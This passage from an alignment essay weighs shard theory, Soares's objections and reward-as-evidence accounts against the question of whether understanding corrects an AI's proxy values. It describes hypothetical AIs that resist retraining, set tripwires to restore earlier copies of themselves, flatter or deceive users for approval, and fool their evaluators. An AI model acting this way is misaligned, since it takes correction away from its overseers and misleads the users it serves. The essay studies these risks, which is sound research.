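Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the character accounts for everything the model does. They describe a possible "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it. It could therefore have a proxy goal outside the Assistant character, even if that character were perfectly caring.

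Marks and colleagues report an odd sign that the model's preferences can affect text it writes outside the Assistant's turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message announcing a coin flip, where heads meant a task it liked and tails a harmful one. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, its pretrained counterpart usually showed no preference. Marks and colleagues think this and similar observations don't settle the question. They expect much larger amounts of reinforcement learning to create more room for motives unrelated to any character, but they hadn't noticed their character-based account of AI behavior becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew a lot.

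This reply comes closest to removing the gap between knowing and caring. If a model's behavior came entirely from a character who cares about people, the model's knowledge of their welfare would guide what it did. But if training selects a different character, or if something besides the character influences behavior, the model's training text only makes the gap less likely.

### Whether understanding corrects a proxy

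Shard theory gives little reason to hope that an AI will outgrow a proxy value as it comes to understand people better. A learner judges any change to itself by the values it already has, which is why the juice-lover refuses the electrode. Turner's diamond AI reasons the same way once it understands its own training. It predicts that some updates would weaken its interest in diamonds and so lead to fewer diamonds, and it plans to prevent those updates. It might set up tripwires that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values start to drift.

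Turner's reasoning about diamonds doesn't depend on the value being a good one, so it also applies to an AI that values users' approval. If the developers propose to retrain this AI to give more honest advice, it predicts that the advice will often be unwelcome and that its successors will receive less approval, so the approval shard counts against the retraining. The AI's knowledge of human welfare helps it protect the proxy, because it can use that knowledge to predict which truths people will resent and which harms they will eventually discover.

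The refusal to wirehead doesn't protect users from flattery or deception either. An AI that values approval would defeat that value by deluding itself into thinking that people are pleased, so it has a reason not to, just as the juice-lover has a reason to refuse the electrode. But it could still satisfy the value by flattering or misleading users, because their approval would be real.

Turner expects an AI to steer towards typical examples of whatever it values. A typical case of approval is a satisfied person saying thank you, not a frightened person praising the AI under threat. An AI that values approval is therefore more likely to flatter people than to coerce them, which makes the picture less bleak.

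An AI that wanted its developers' approval would have some reason to accept retraining, since they would be pleased if it did and alarmed if it resisted, but an AI that cared only about the present user's reaction would not. One that wanted the approval people would give if they knew all the facts might behave much like an AI that wanted their welfare. More understanding would make each AI better at getting the kind of approval it valued, but wouldn't change which kind it valued.

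Reflection can correct a value when stronger values oppose it. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the tendency, because most of his values favour treating her well. An AI whose strongest value is approval could use the same kind of self-knowledge to avoid situations that trigger concern for the user, if that concern interfered with getting approval.

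### Imperfect values and wrong values

Many alignment researchers think that any flaw in an AI's values will become disastrous once the AI optimizes hard enough. Turner argued in November 2022 that this holds for an agent that searches for the plan with the highest score, but not for an agent with values in shard theory's sense. A person's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small influences, such as reaching for candy when they see it or looking for some when hungry. If a few of these were removed, the person would still like candy. Because they have no single candy score to maximize, they have no reason to look for strange inputs that exploit errors in such a score.

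Turner contrasts a child who cares about working hard and behaving well with one who cares about doing whatever their mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. The second child has a reason to look for plans that fool her, and will find more of these plans as the child becomes cleverer. The first has no such reason, because fooling her wouldn't get any work done. Turner applies the point to diamonds in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), arguing that an agent that cares only about an evaluation of its diamond-making doesn't care about diamonds.

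His sketch of a diamond-seeking planner also searches much less aggressively than the agents he criticizes. It starts with an empty plan, considers five possible changes at a time and accepts the first that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, then repeats this until it finds no improvement. In the earlier calculation, choosing among 5 plans did much less damage than choosing among 1,000, although many small improvements can still add up to a large change in the plan.

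This defence works for values that are blurred versions of the right one, but not for a value directed at something else. Turner says that a superintelligent AI that mainly valued paperclips and cared nothing for people would be fatal. An AI that has come to value approval resembles the child who cares about the mother's evaluation, so Turner's own argument explains why it would be dangerous. One critic made a similar point about the two designs, arguing that if the flaw is bad enough, an evaluation-seeker manipulates the evaluator, while an agent with its own values competes with people for resources.

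In a more borderline example from Turner, one student is slightly more motivated by grades and learns some test-taking tricks, while another is slightly more motivated by learning and forgets a few quizzes. Both care about school and will probably do well. Wanting good grades is a proxy for wanting to learn, and it does little harm as long as the two go together and the student also has some interest in the subject. An assistant's desire for approval could be equally harmless in most conversations. Charles Foster cautions that an influence instilled in one setting may not become active in another where it is needed, which applies to both intended and unintended values.

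### Soares's doubt about reflection

Nate Soares doubts that anyone can predict which values will survive once an AI starts to reflect. He expects training on difficult tasks to produce many goals besides diamonds. Some would be unrelated, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and others would only resemble the intended goal, such as valuing glittering things or being close to diamonds. The AI then has to settle the conflicts among these goals as it reflects, and small differences in how it does so could completely change which values survive.

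His examples involve people. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might conclude that they should care just as much about distant victims, or that they needn't care so much about nearby ones. In another example, someone loves mocking a rival group and feels only slightly uneasy about it, but the unease might be what remains after careful thought.

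In Turner's November 2022 essay, an imagined Soares suggests that an AI that gets smarter will implicitly consider more options, and so find the plans that exploit its own mistakes. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smart" in a way that deludes it, because it can predict that this would lead to fewer diamonds.

That answers a worry about self-deception, but Soares's main doubt is about which value will do the judging, and Turner's answer assumes that the diamond shard already has significant power. Elsewhere Turner lists this as an open question, asking how to prevent other shards from removing the diamond shard. He also worries that an AI's picture of itself could change suddenly. An AI that has thought of itself as a robot might discover that it is running on a server farm, and it is unclear what "being near diamonds" would then mean to it. Part of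 the disagreement comes from different standards. Soares judged the plan as a way to build an AI that maximizes diamonds, while Turner later stressed that he was aiming only for one that makes a lot of them.

If Soares is right, his objection also weakens the case that reflection entrenches a proxy. An assistant might be in a similar position to the person who enjoys mocking rivals, with a strong wish to be liked and a faint sense that its flattery makes people worse off. On reflection, the faint concern could outweigh the wish, but Soares gives no reason to expect that it usually would, and developers couldn't rely on a process whose result they can't predict.

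### Reward as evidence about value

Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers an account in which understanding alone could change what an agent wants. He argues that standard reinforcement learning gives reward two jobs that can come apart in people. It updates the learner, and it is also what the learner tries to obtain. In one common method, a learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how good each situation s is. After moving to a new situation s′ and receiving a reward r, it calculates

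δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

and adds δ to its old estimate. A mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese learns to value the sound. The reward causes the update, and the estimate is an estimate of future reward.

De Font-Reaulx keeps the update but changes what is being estimated. He proposes that minds aim at a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence of it. He compares this to sight, where signals from the retina are evidence of an object's distance but are not the distance itself. Such an agent wouldn't wirehead, because that would mean deliberately feeding itself misleading evidence.

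In his example of inference, you want a donut, read that it contains 600 calories, and want it less, although you haven't tasted anything. Wentworth and David Lorell made a similar proposal in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). In their example, someone enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. On hearing that they are healthy, the person values them more again, without any new reward. The person then reflects that the disgust probably came from a built-in human aversion to eating insects, and partly discounts it as evidence of what they really value.

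Shard theory can also explain why a donut still tempts someone who knows its calorie count. The calorie count activates a concern for health, which opposes the pull of the donut without weakening it. People who hide their Oreos from themselves seem to know that they will still be tempted. De Font-Reaulx can reply that some optical illusions also persist after people understand them and stop relying on them.

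The accounts differ more clearly over an AI that learns its wish for approval came from raters' mistakes. In shard theory, this discovery is just another fact, and it matters only if some other value responds to it. On the evidential account, the AI should discount the mistaken rewards, as the diner discounted the disgust, and want approval less, so the knowledge would repair the proxy directly.

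Whether the gap returns depends on what the AI takes its rewards to be evidence of. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that learning fails if the reward signals are systematically misleading, as when healthy eating matters but sugar triggers the reward. Suppose a good answer has a true value of 1 and a bad one −1. If raters reverse their verdict at random in 5% of cases, good answers receive 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average and bad ones −0.9, so good answers still rank above bad ones. If raters always reward a certain kind of harmful flattery, answers of that kind average 1 instead of −1, and more examples won't correct the error.

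A more sophisticated learner might suspect that its raters have this weakness and compare two hypotheses. One is that approval matters and the rewards measure it accurately. The other is that welfare matters and the rewards come from people who can judge only what pleases them. Both predict the same rewards, so no number of rewards can change the odds between them. If the learner began at 3 to 1 in favour of welfare, it would stay there. The ideal reasoner in the earlier calculation abandoned welfare after a handful of conflicts because it thought the raters' errors were random.

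The outcome therefore depends mostly on the initial odds, which developers would have to get right. The classical argument's instruction to adopt the right values had the same weakness, and de Font-Reaulx's theory doesn't say which values are right either. He defines basic value by its role in a mind and gives the example of Kurt, who aims at holiness even if no such thing exists. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, by Wentworth and Lorell, likewise compares human values to a fictional character, because people can learn about their values only through their rewards, which act as a kind of screen. An AI could reason flawlessly about its own basic value even if that value had nothing to do with human welfare.

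Even in people, it is debatable when a reward should count as evidence of what they value. A commenter in *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* describes a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't want to and never does. The commenter thinks hurting people might still be one of the sadist's values, outweighed by others, which is roughly what a shard theorist would say. The reply is that the proposal was not about trade-offs. On the evidential view, the sadist can treat the pleasure as a poor guide to what they value, as the diner did with the disgust.

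Current training methods aren't designed to work this way. paul_dfr, a commenter who also distinguishes reward as the thing an agent seeks from reward as evidence of that thing, knew of no prominent algorithm that fits the second description well. The closest candidates include methods in which an AI treats a person's preferences as unknown and learns about them from what the person does. A language model might still pick up the habit from human writing, in which people often decide that they never really wanted what they had been pursuing. Researchers could test for it by telling a model trained on approval which of its past ratings were mistaken, then giving it choices in which no grader would reward a change. If the model's tendency to seek approval weakened only when some other concern was active, that would favour shard theory. If it weakened in all situations, the model would be treating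 its rewards as evidence.
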